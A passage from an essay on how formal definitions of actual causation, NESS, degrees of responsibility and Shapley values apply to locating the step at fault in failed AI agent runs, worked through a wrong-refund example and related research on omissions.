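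Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is right, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### The verdict depends on the model

If we leave out the variables for hitting the bottle, the model has a single equation, BS = ST or BT, in which Suzy and Billy play the same part. No definition applied to this model can give them different verdicts. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that both throws are causes under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, only the two throws together are a cause.

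The same happens if we leave D out of the template case. This is a serious problem in practice, because D stands for something that did not happen. A trajectory records the figure the agent wrote, but it may not show that a template would otherwise have filled in the field. Someone who builds the model from the trajectory alone could easily leave out D, even though the verdict depends on it.

A story about a train shows how far the verdict can move. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on and the train arrives. Did flipping the switch cause the arrival? Halpern compares three models:

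| Variables between the switch and the arrival | 2001 and 2005 versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Which track the train takes | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Whether the left track is blocked, whether the right track is blocked | Cause | Not a cause |
| Whether the train goes on the left track, whether it goes on the right track | Cause | Cause |

In the last model, we freeze "the train is not on the left track" and leave the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive.

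If we treat the train as on the left track exactly when it is not on the right one, this last model has the same equations as the bottle example, taking Billy's throw for granted. Suzy's throw corresponds to flipping the switch, her hit to the right-hand track and Billy's to the left-hand one. Any rule that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the two cases alike. This is a problem because most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but few would say that flipping the switch made the train arrive. Halpern distinguishes the cases by also considering how normal each contingency is. An agent that chooses between two copies of the same outdated price list seems more like the engineer than like Suzy, but the equations alone don't show this.

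Adding variables to a model can also turn a non-cause into a cause. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go. If the model includes only the votes and the outcome, the second person's vote is not a cause under the modified definition. Had that person voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, and everyone would still have gone because the first person's choice would have won. Halpern thinks both of the first two votes should be causes, and gets this result by adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome. We can then hold fixed the fact that the second rule did not apply. With that fixed, if the second person votes to stay, the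 majority decides and nobody goes.

Halpern sees this flexibility as a strength, because the variables in a model show what its author cares about. Someone who includes the mechanism presumably wants to know which mechanism was at work. This is reasonable, but someone who already wants a particular verdict can often find variables that produce it. Two people may reach different verdicts on the same run without disagreeing about anything that happened, and they can only find out why by comparing their models.

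The values that a variable can take can also affect what counts as a cause. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the smaller polluter is not a cause if the larger one could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, but it is a cause if the larger one could also have dumped, say, 50. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause in either case.

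In the template case, I assumed that the agent either writes the full price or leaves the field blank. If we give A a third value, "writes half the price", then setting A to that value corrects the amount without freezing anything, so the agent's step is an ordinary but-for cause. We would therefore find this step by replacing the mistake with the correct action, but not by deleting it. If the template overwrites any figure that differs from its own, however, correcting the agent's step would change nothing unless we also froze the template.

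### How much computation the definitions need

Checking one contingency is easy once we have the equations. The difficulty is that there may be a huge number of contingencies to check. Researchers have worked out how hard the problem is in the worst case:

| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are binary | Never more than one event |
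| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if all variables are binary | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer is quick to confirm once someone supplies the right evidence, which here is a contingency. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class, and nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly. Σ₂ᴾ is presumably harder, because even with the right contingency we would still have to check all the subsets in AC2(b). The D classes require both finding a contingency that works for the whole set and showing that none works for any smaller part. The 2015 change thus made the definition easier to compute as well as simpler to state.

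Suppose an agent's run has 50 steps, with one binary variable for each step and a separate one for the outcome. To test whether step 1 is a cause under the modified definition, we have to decide for each of the 49 later steps whether to freeze it, which gives 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 563 trillion. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take almost 18 years. For step 45, there are only 32 combinations, because only the five later steps matter. Freezing the earlier steps makes no difference, since they would keep their values anyway.

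To find every cause, including joint ones, we have to test every combination in which each of the 50 steps is changed, held at its actual value or left to respond to the other changes. There are 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 23 billion years.

We can keep the search manageable by limiting how many steps we freeze. If we freeze at most two, we have only 1,226 combinations to check for step 1. Freezing one variable is enough in the bottle, template and bank examples, so this limit may miss few causes, though it could miss one that several backups hide.

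But these figures assume that we have equations. For a real agent, we have to test each combination by rerunning the agent from the changed step while keeping some later steps as recorded. If a rerun takes five minutes, 1,226 reruns take more than four days, and repeating any of them to allow for chance would take longer.

### Attempts to make it feasible

Checking whether a candidate is a cause can take less time than it does in the worst case. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving (2019)* expresses this check as a logical formula and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) recast the problem as one of optimization and could check a candidate in seconds in models with more than 8,000 variables. Their method needs the model's complete equations and works only with binary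 variables.

Listing all the causes is much harder than checking one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method that provably finds all the actual causes under the modified definition and nothing else. It starts from the outcome that did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values could have produced it. It then checks which sets of variables could have brought about such a combination, with the rest of the contingency at its actual values. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the method finished all 390 test models, which had up to 15 variables, but ran out of memory with 16 variables. Each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so even on a bigger machine the method would fall far short of handling 50 steps.

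Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, give up the guarantee of finding every cause to save time. Their basic method builds up interventions one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each stage. It needs a way to check whether the outcome still happens, such as a simulator or, in principle, rerunning an agent, but it doesn't need equations. A second method splits the search into smaller ones, using the graph of which variables depend on which. On a model of ten attackers trying to steal an encryption key, with over a hundred variables, it found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds.

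However, that took around 60,000 evaluations of the model. If each evaluation were a five-minute rerun of an agent, the search would take about seven months.

Reyd and colleagues also tested the second method on incorrect graphs. When they added one false dependency per variable, it still found every cause, typically with about 1.8 times as many evaluations. When they removed up to one real dependency per variable, it found the exact set of causes in only 40% of the models, and with up to two removed, in 14%. Including a doubtful dependency is therefore safer than leaving it out. A language-model agent usually reads the whole record so far before it takes the next step, so the safe graph has an arrow from every step to every later one. But the method saves time when each variable depends directly on only a few others, and most steps in that graph depend on many.

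The modified definition counts an event as a cause if at least one contingency reveals the dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample contingencies at random and calculate how much changing the event affects the outcome on average. They tested this on models made of many copies of the Suzy and Billy story. Listing all the causes exactly hit a one-hour limit at 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. The versions that froze variables were right at least 85% of the time up to 73–89 variables. Freezing improved accuracy, with an average of 94% against 86% without it for the same number of samples.

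This test was favourable to the method because the copies did not affect one another and each copy offered only two rivals to choose between, so a guess would have been right half the time. As Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge, sampling can miss a dependence that shows up under only a few contingencies, and finding it may then take as much work as searching through all of them.

Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, think the whole approach is unsuited to long processes because it assumes that someone already knows which variables depend on which and can intervene on them. Their example is losing a point in an Atari game, where there are almost 30,000 variables at each moment and tens of millions in a short game. They propose to do without a graph of these dependencies and to learn from data how likely the outcome is from each state of the process. Roughly,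 an event is then a cause if it raises the lowest probability of the outcome that later actions could achieve.

The objection is weaker for AI agents than for video games. A run may have only dozens of steps, and we can force a step by inserting the recorded text in its place. But nobody has the equations, so for now the definitions seem most useful on a small model of the steps and backups that plausibly mattered. The refund run needs six variables and the template case four, few enough for a computer to list every cause exactly. The hard part is deciding which variables to include and checking, by rerunning the agent if necessary, whether the equations are true.

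## Which step is at fault when several errors were each enough?

With the rest of the record held fixed, neither the old policy (P) nor the misread date (M) is a but-for cause of the wrong refund, because each was enough by itself to cause it. But it would be strange to conclude that neither contributed.

The standard example of this kind of overdetermination is a forest fire. Lightning strikes a tree, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. If the wood was so wet that it took both to start the fire, each is a but-for cause. If the wood was dry enough that either would have started the fire alone, neither is a but-for cause, even though both are causes. P and M are like the lightning and the match in the dry forest, while K and R are like them in the wet one, because the wrong refund needed both K and R.

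### What each test makes of the two misreadings

With the equation F = (P or M) and K and R, only K and R are but-for causes. R was not a mistake, so K is the only mistake among them. Identifying only K may be enough for someone who wants one repair, but it is a poor account of what happened because the shop would never learn about the old policy page.

The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions let us test P under a contingency in which the agent read the date correctly (M = 0). The equation then becomes F = P and K and R, so the outcome depends on P. The definitions also require P to be enough for the outcome under this contingency, and it is, whether M stays at 0 or goes back to 1. P is therefore a cause, and so is M by the same argument.

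Under the modified definition we may freeze M only at its actual value of 1, and then changing P doesn't prevent the wrong refund. Changing both P and M does prevent it, so together they are a joint cause and each is part of it. Halpern counts this as a point in favor of the modified definition, because the older versions give the same verdict on the dry forest and the wet one, while the modified version gives different verdicts. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense.

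However, whether an error is a cause or only part of one depends on how we write the model. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire model for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". For the refund run, these would be "only the policy was wrong", "only the date was wrong" and "both were wrong", and the amount is wrong if any of them is true. If we correct P and freeze "only the date was wrong" at its actual value of false, all three variables are false and the amount is right, so P is a cause by itself. If we add only the variable "only the date was wrong", P is a cause and M is not even part of one.

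If we instead store the same information in a single variable with four values (neither is wrong, only the policy is wrong, only the date is wrong, or both are wrong), there is nothing useful to freeze, and P is again part of a joint cause. Since two models with the same content can give different results, it seems unwise to rely much on the distinction.

### The NESS test

Lawyers have another way to deal with overdetermination, which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked out from the 1980s on. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that the event belongs to a set of events that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough on its own.

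In the refund run, {P, K, R} is a sufficient set, and P is a necessary element of it because K and R alone would not have produced a wrong amount. M would also have produced a wrong amount, but that doesn't matter because M is not in the set. By the same reasoning, M is a cause because it is a necessary element of the sufficient set {M, K, R}. K and R are necessary elements of both sets.

| Test | P | M | K | R |
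|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | Cause | Cause |
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

The last two rows are closely related. We can prevent the wrong refund only by breaking both sufficient sets, which means removing K, or R, or P and M together. These are exactly the causes under the modified definition. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, combines the modified definition with a check that the event's effect actually reached the outcome. Du and Chen prove that this combination agrees with NESS on monotone models, where an additional error can never turn a failure into a success.

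### What counts as enough?

The main difficulty with NESS is the word "sufficient". Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, discusses Wright's case in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for Victoria's death, which would make Paula's act a cause. Wright replies that the sufficient set must also include Victoria's being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that this addition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because either she is alive at that point and the poison kills her, or she is already dead. He also asks where the additions would stop, since the poison also works only if she isn't immune and nobody has given her an antidote.

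Halpern solves this by defining sufficiency with structural equations. A set of events is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome in every situation the model allows, even when we hold fixed any other facts about what actually happened. If we hold fixed the fact that the poison did not kill Victoria, she lives in a situation where Sharon doesn't shoot, so the poisoning is not strongly sufficient.

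The resulting "causal NESS test" agrees with the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition on all the examples in the paper that introduced that definition, but not in general. Suppose A and B both vote for a candidate. The candidate wins if A votes for her or if two scanners both record B's vote. If A were not voting for the candidate, A would tamper with the scanners and set both to zero. The two scanner readings cause the win only jointly under the 2005 definition, whereas each is a cause by itself under the causal NESS test. Halpern proves that the causal NESS test never yields a joint cause.

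Requiring a cause to guarantee the outcome in every situation can also leave an outcome without any cause. If the model includes an outside variable for whether the payment service is working, no set of the agent's steps guarantees a wrong refund, because the service might be down. Halpern gives the example of an election that bad weather would have cancelled. He deals with the problem by requiring the guarantee only in a chosen set of situations.

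Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that Halpern's test is not a correct version of Wright's, because it can miss an ordinary but-for cause. In one example, a trainee assassin loses his nerve, so his supervisor shoots the victim instead. Her shot is a but-for cause because the victim would have lived without it. But in this model one of the two always shoots, so the death is guaranteed even when the set contains no events, and no event is necessary.

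Beckers instead treats each equation as a combination of causal laws. The equation W = P or M, for example, contains one law by which the old policy makes the amount wrong and another by which the misread date does. One event directly causes another if it is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the other under a single equation. An event is a cause of an outcome if a chain of direct causes leads from it to that outcome. P directly causes the wrong amount, which together with K and R directly causes the wrong refund, so P is a cause of F. Paula's poisoning is not a cause because no such chain leads from the poison to the death.

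These chains sometimes start from events that should not count as causes. If Suzy had not thrown her rock, Billy's would have hit the bottle, and a chain would have led from her not throwing to the broken glass. Beckers calls it unacceptable to count her not throwing as a cause, so he adds the counterfactual condition that some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome along the same path or part of it. A correct reading contributes nothing to a wrong amount, so P and M meet this condition, and all four events in the refund run are still causes.

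NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definitions disagree about whether something that was never used can be a cause. Suppose the agent can read the policy from a cached copy or from an archive, both are out of date, and it opens the archive. Under NESS, the outdated cached copy did not cause the agent to read the wrong policy, because the agent never opened it. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, the cached copy is a cause, because it would have mattered if the agent had opened it. This case has the same equations as one that Beckers uses to show that NESS and the 2005 definition can disagree. Under the modified definition, the cached copy and the choice of the archive are a joint cause. The model is not monotone, since opening the cached copy exposes the agent to one outdated text and spares it the other.

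NESS gives the better account of this run, though the shop should update both copies. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as still the most influential account of actual causality, but notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several.

### Degree of responsibility

The NESS verdicts don't show that the outcome depended more directly on K than on P. Chockler and Halpern measure how directly an outcome depends on an event by the event's degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

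In an election that ends 11–0, no single vote makes a difference. If five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the winner's six remaining votes would have been decisive. So N is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. After a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501, and after a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

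In the refund run, the outcome depends on P only after one other change, correcting M. P therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does M. The outcome depends on K and R without any other change, so each has a degree of 1. If the agent had made a third mistake that was also enough to make the amount wrong, P, M and the third mistake would each have had a degree of 1/3.

Halpern (2014) calls the formula naive in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Suppose one person controls eight votes, which he can split between the candidates, another controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. The second person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one change, splitting the eight votes 4–4, would make her votes decisive. Her degree would still be 1/2 if she controlled one vote and he controlled 1,000.

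Halpern mentions several alternatives, such as giving the variables weights or halving the degree with each further change. Another is to use the fraction of possible changes that would make the event decisive. Three of the eight other ways to cast the first person's votes would do so, which gives the second person a degree of 3/8. Halpern has not explored this proposal's consequences. For P it seems to give 1, since the only possible change to M makes P decisive, and the difference between P and K would disappear.

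### The Shapley value

The four degrees in the refund run add up to 3, so they can't be shares of a single failure. To get shares, we can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among those who jointly produced it. We start from a run in which none of the four events has happened and add them one at a time. An event's Shapley value is the fraction of the 24 possible orders in which adding that event turns the outcome into a wrong refund.

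P makes the difference only if K and R are already there and M is not. That happens in two of the 24 orders, K, R, P, M and R, K, P, M, so P's value is 2/24, or 1/12. M has the same value. K makes the difference if R and at least one misreading are already there. This happens in all six orders where K comes last, and in the four orders where K comes third and R and one misreading come before it. K's value is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and R has the same value. The four values add up to 1.

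As a formula, let v(S) be 1 if the events in S are enough for the wrong refund and 0 if they are not. With n events in total, the Shapley value of event i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. For P, only S = {K, R} contributes, and its term is 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12.

If the shop overpaid by $60, this would charge $5 to each misreading and $25 each to the skipped check and the payment. But the payment was not a mistake. If we take it as given and divide the loss among the three mistakes, which can be ordered in only six ways, P and M each get 1/6 ($10) and K gets 2/3 ($40). The charge for each misreading has doubled, although nothing about the run has changed. The degrees of responsibility of P, M and K are the same whether or not R is on the list.

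| Event | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| P or M in the refund run | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| K or R in the refund run | 1 | 5/12 |
| Lightning or match, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lightning or match, both needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| One winning vote in a 6–5 win | 1 | 1/6 |

(The Shapley values for the elections divide the win among the votes for the winner.)

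The two forest fires show the difference most clearly. The Shapley value divides one outcome among its causes, so the lightning and the match get equal shares in both fires. The degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on each event, which differs between the fires. Splitting a company's loss or a penalty in training requires shares, while the degree is for finding out how many other things would have had to go right. Neither number shows that correcting P would achieve nothing if the rest of the record stayed fixed.

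### How methods for AI agents choose

Most methods for finding the step at fault in an agent's run return only one step, so they can return P or M, or neither, but not both. If we assume that all the steps after P become correct, the rule that picks the earliest decisive error returns P, simply because P came first.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that allows more than one step. It looks for the smallest set of steps whose joint correction would produce the expected output, leaving out steps that only pass on earlier information, which would presumably exclude R. With the later record held fixed, the smallest set in the refund run is {K}. If the shop had no check, the set would be {P, M}. However, *FALAT* lets the later steps adapt to the correction. If the agent would then read the date correctly, correcting P is enough by itself.

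Searching only for the smallest set can also miss other errors. In the refund run, {P, M} is a minimal set too, because correcting both misreadings works and correcting only one does not, but the search ignores it because {K} has fewer members. The smallest set is enough for someone who wants the easiest repair, if all corrections take about the same effort, but someone who wants to know everything that went wrong should ask for all the minimal sets.

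*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns fault to only one step. If correcting a single step would rescue the run, it looks for the earliest such step. If several errors contributed and no single correction is enough, it chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. The table compares these rules on the refund run and on a run in a shop with no check. In the last row, the agent again misreads the date 70% of the time.

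| Rule | Refund run | Shop with no check |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, later steps correct | P | P |
| Smallest set of mistakes, later record fixed | {K} | {P, M} |
| Most helpful correction, later record fixed | K | Tie, since neither P nor M helps |
| Most helpful correction, same agent continues | K | P |

In the shop with no check, correcting P lowers the probability of a wrong refund from 1 to 0.7, while correcting M leaves it at 1 because the agent has already read the old policy. Correcting P helps only because P comes first, so the agent gets another chance to read the date. If the agent had read the date before the policy, correcting M would have lowered the probability instead.

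Wang and colleagues' procedure can give yet another answer. To test a step, they correct it and every step before it, keep the rest of the run as recorded, and simulate the result. In the refund run, correcting P alone leaves the outcome wrong. Correcting P and M makes it right, so the outcome changes at M, even though correcting M alone would not have changed it. This amounts to using one of the 24 orders in the Shapley calculation. Averaging over all of them would remove the effect of M's position in the run, but would take more simulations.

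Du and Chen give each agent a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. The degree is 1 divided by the total number of members in the joint cause and variables frozen to reveal it. For P and M, the joint cause has two members and nothing is frozen, so each gets 1/2. They compared this method with others on simulated robot accidents, including a set in which either of two commands was enough to cause the accident. Scoring one step at a time, as in Shah's Causal Agent Replay, gave neither command any responsibility, and language models asked to name a culprit could name only one of the two.

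Du and Chen's system had no error on these accidents and the Shapley value had a large one, but that comparison shows little because the correct answers were degrees of responsibility, limited to agents that had breached a duty, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

Some pairs of accidents have identical transcripts even though both commands took effect in one accident, while in the other a lockout stopped the second command before it could do anything. No method based only on the transcript can tell the two accidents apart. The refund run may have a similar problem. The record shows both misreadings, but the agent may have seen "15 days", assumed that any shop would refund in full after so short a time, and never used the policy. In that case, the date alone caused the wrong amount, and the old policy was an unused backup.

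### How often does no single correction work?

Little is known about how often failed runs contain several errors that were each enough to cause the failure. Rahman and colleagues found some failed runs without a single decisive mistake, and Wang and colleagues' definition allows for such runs. Rafi and colleagues say that failures with a single decisive step are common and concentrate on those, partly to match the labels in the benchmark they use. Those labels can't show how common such failures are, because the annotators had to choose one agent and one step for every failed run.

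Du and Chen had a team of language models solve school mathematics problems, with several solvers and an aggregator that was required to combine their answers in a prescribed way, and deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both causes. Each was a but-for cause, so correcting either would have prevented the failure. The finding is therefore not evidence that runs with several errors that were each enough are frequent. These cases resemble a misreading followed by a skipped check, with no second misreading. They show that a single label often leaves out a cause, and that one correction is often enough to prevent the failure.

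To measure the rate directly, one would correct each mistake alone, then correct pairs of mistakes in the runs that still fail. If the agent continues freely after a correction and fails again, the reason may be a second error that was already in the original run, as with P and M, or a new error that it made only in the rerun. Only the first case means the original failure was overdetermined.

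## When can something not done be the step at fault?

The skipped check (K) has counted as a cause under every test so far, yet it is something the agent did not do. Philosophers disagree about whether such an omission can cause anything. Some hold that a cause must transfer energy or force to its effect, which a check that never happened cannot do. Helen Beebee accepts that omissions help to explain outcomes but denies that they cause them. The shop can perhaps leave this dispute alone, since a check would have stopped the wrong refund whether or not we call its omission a cause. It still has to decide which omissions count and where in the run they belong.

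### Too many candidates, and no line in the record

*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) gives an example in which Mary agrees to water Sam's plant while Sam is away for the weekend, but doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would say that Mary's failure to water the plant caused its death, and her failure passes the but-for test because the plant would have lived if she had watered it. But the plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, so his failure passes the test too, as does everyone else's. Philosophers call the difficulty of singling out Mary the selection problem.

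The refund run has the same problem. The agent did not make the required check, but it also did not ask a manager, reopen the policy page or count the days on a calendar. Nobody else in the shop looked at the refund before it went out. Any of these acts could have prevented the error, so each omission is a candidate for the step at fault.

The other problem is location. A trajectory records what the agent did, so K has no line of its own. Suppose the full record has nine steps. The agent looks up the order (1), reads the policy (2), reads the date (3), works out the amount (4), fills in the refund form (5), tells the customer what to expect (6), issues the refund (7), sends a receipt (8) and closes the case (9). Someone who has to give K a step number could reasonably choose any of three:

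| Where to put K | Step | If the agent makes the check there instead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check first became possible | 5 | The right refund goes out |
| The last moment it would have helped | 7 | The right refund goes out, but the customer has already heard the wrong amount |
| Where the agent gave up on the task or treated it as finished | 9 | The check finds the error, but the money has gone |

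Step 5 is the best place for a reminder, because a check there spares the customer a wrong message. But the agent had not yet broken any rule at step 5, because the shop requires a check before payment and there was still time to make one. The agent missed that deadline only at step 7, so step 7 seems the better answer if the question is about fault. However, step 7 is also R, so someone who reads the label "step 7" cannot tell whether it refers to the missing check or to the payment, which was not a mistake.

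Step 9 fails the but-for test here. Blaming such a step makes more sense when a run ends with the job undone. If the agent had passed the customer to a colleague without paying anything, the right refund would still have been possible at the end, and the handover would be the step where the agent gave up.

### A variable for what did not happen

Structural models handle omissions easily. K = 1 means that something did not happen, but K enters the equations like any other variable.

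This doesn't solve the selection problem. Let Q be 1 if no manager looked at the refund before it went out, and suppose a manager would have stopped it. Then

F = (P or M) and K and R and Q.

Q is now a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, like K. We can leave Q out of the model, but then we have made the selection ourselves before running any test.

It doesn't solve the location problem either, because K has no time attached to it. We could replace it with three variables, one for each step at which the agent could have checked and did not:

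F = (P or M) and K₅ and K₆ and K₇ and R.

A check at any of the three steps would have prevented the loss, so all three omissions are but-for causes. When we took the payment as given and divided the $60 loss by Shapley value, each misreading got $10 and the skipped check got $40. With three variables for the check, each misreading gets $3 and the check gets $54 in total, only because we counted the agent's missed opportunities separately.

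### Omissions that break a norm

The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed in 2005 that an omission causes an outcome only if the missing act was a "normal would-be preventer" of it. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. It would have been normal for Mary to water the plant, because she had agreed to, but not for George Bush. The required check is also a normal would-be preventer, but a manager's chance look at the refund is not.

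Henne and colleagues tested whether ordinary judgments follow this pattern. In one experiment, 58 people read about an invented ball game in which Zach fails to tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is, and the opponent knocks Harmon out. Half read that the rules allowed players in Zach's position to talk to players in Harmon's, and half read that the rules forbade it. Zach's silence made the same difference in both versions, but 72% said it caused Harmon to go out when talking was allowed, compared with 24% when it was forbidden.

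Another experiment, with 65 people, is closer to the refund run because it includes a backup. Janet's job is to oil a machine. Neither she nor Kate oils it, and it breaks down. When Kate was the backup, 95% of participants said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown and 92% said that Kate's did. When Kate had no such duty, the figures were 96% and 21%. Most participants therefore named both omissions as causes only when both broke a norm. In the refund run, the check backs up the agent's reading much as Kate backs up Janet.

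Participants may have said "caused" to express blame, or because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. To reduce this worry, Henne and colleagues gave 136 people a memory task instead. All read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and were later asked to recall the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered "caused", compared with 48% when she was not. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but it is weaker evidence against the blame explanation, since someone who blames Kate may also misremember the verb.

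The same paper tests Beebee's view that people call omissions causes because they confuse causing with explaining. If she is right, more reflective people should perhaps do so less. Among 148 students, scores on a test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference. There was also no detectable difference between asking whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown and asking whether the machine broke down because of it, with average answers of 10.73 and 10.63 on a scale from 1 to 14. Henne and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference is weak evidence.

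In the shop's case, the appeal to norms works because a rule requires the check. Many tasks given to AI agents have no such rules, so whoever labels the run has to decide what the agent should have done. The two senses of "normal" can also conflict. An agent that skips the check 90% of the time is still doing something it shouldn't, even though skipping the check is usual for it.

Another effect may lead people to overlook K even when the rule is clear. In many studies, people have judged actions to be more causal than inactions with the same result. Psychologists call this the action effect. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, reproduced it with everyday stories. In one, if the motor of Ned's boat is in the lock position, the boat starts when he turns the key. Ned either puts the motor in that position or finds it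 there and leaves it alone. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the boat started because he changed the motor's position, or because he did not.

They then changed the stories so that something else was also enough for the outcome. The boat, for instance, would have started anyway because the gear was in neutral. The effect reversed:

| Experiment | Participants | Action | Inaction |
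|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, which the outcome needed | 806 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Two factors, either enough | 806 | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| New stories, both factors needed | 851 | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| New stories, either factor enough | 844 | 3.26 | 4.50 |

People did not rate actions higher in every row, so the force that actions transfer probably does not explain the ratings. Henne and colleagues suggest that people more readily imagine an action undone than an inaction replaced by an action. When people imagine Ned's action undone, it seems important if the boat needed it to start and unimportant if the boat would have started anyway. This explanation fits all four rows, but there is little direct evidence for it. When the researchers asked people which alternatives seemed relevant, the answers did not explain the action effect.

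The wrong refund needed both K and R, so the ordinary action effect would lead a reader to favor R. But the effect is fairly small, and inactions still got high ratings in the rows without a second sufficient factor. I suspect a bigger and more basic problem in practice is that a reader may never notice the check is missing, and so cannot rate it. The stories told participants that Ned left the motor alone, but a trajectory may not mention the check.

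### Would the missing act have helped?

An omission can break a norm and still make no difference to the outcome. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, an English case from 1968, three night watchmen fell ill after drinking tea and went to a hospital's casualty department. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who said the men should go home and call their own doctors. One of them, Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The court held that the doctor should have examined him. But it dismissed his widow's claim because there was no reasonable prospect of giving him the antidote in time, so he would probably have died anyway.

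Whether an omission was the step at fault depends on what one supposes would have been done instead. In a case of arsenic poisoning, the court considered how long a proper examination, admission to the hospital and treatment would have taken. It did not assume a doctor who recognized the poisoning immediately and had the antidote ready.

The same question applies to K, because the refund example has so far assumed that the check would have caught the wrong amount. If the shop's check only confirmed that a refund did not exceed the price paid, a full refund would have passed. Skipping the check would then have broken the rule without causing the wrong refund, as in Barnett's case. Even a good check could have failed if the agent had just repeated its calculation with the wrong policy and date.

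Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, in *Marbles in Inaction*, call this the underspecification problem. Taking away an action usually leaves one fairly clear alternative, but there are many ways to do something that nobody did. Their answer is a version of the counterfactual simulation model, in which people judge causes by imagining what would otherwise have happened. For an omission x and an outcome y, the strength of the causal judgment depends on

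P(y′ ≠ y | S, do(x′)).

Here S is everything that actually happened, do(x′) adds the missing act to the situation, and y′ is the outcome that follows. There are many ways to perform the act, so the model samples them and calculates how often the outcome changes. Suppose the agent would have reopened the policy and the order and found the error in 60% of the checks it might have made, and would only have repeated its sum in the other 40%. K is then 0.6. If the shop's rule requires the agent to reopen both pages, K rises to nearly 1.

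The researchers tested the model on 476 people, using animations in which ball A stays still while ball B either rolls through a small gate or misses it. Some participants rated to what extent B went through, or missed, because A did not hit it. Others judged how likely it was that a collision would have changed the result. A random knock is more likely to send a ball away from a small gate than through it, so the model predicts that people will see A's inaction as more of a cause when B went through. The ratings matched this prediction.

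Ratings were also higher when people had reason to expect a particular kind of collision. Some had watched four clips in which A always knocked B through the gate, or always kept it out. Others read that a player controlled A and wanted to help or hinder B. The model's predictions correlated with the average causal ratings at 0.97, though over only six conditions.

In a second experiment, with 65 people, a wall could stand in only two places, so it was obvious what would have happened if it had moved. The average ratings were similar whether the ball went through the gate or missed it (87.5 and 89.0 out of 100).

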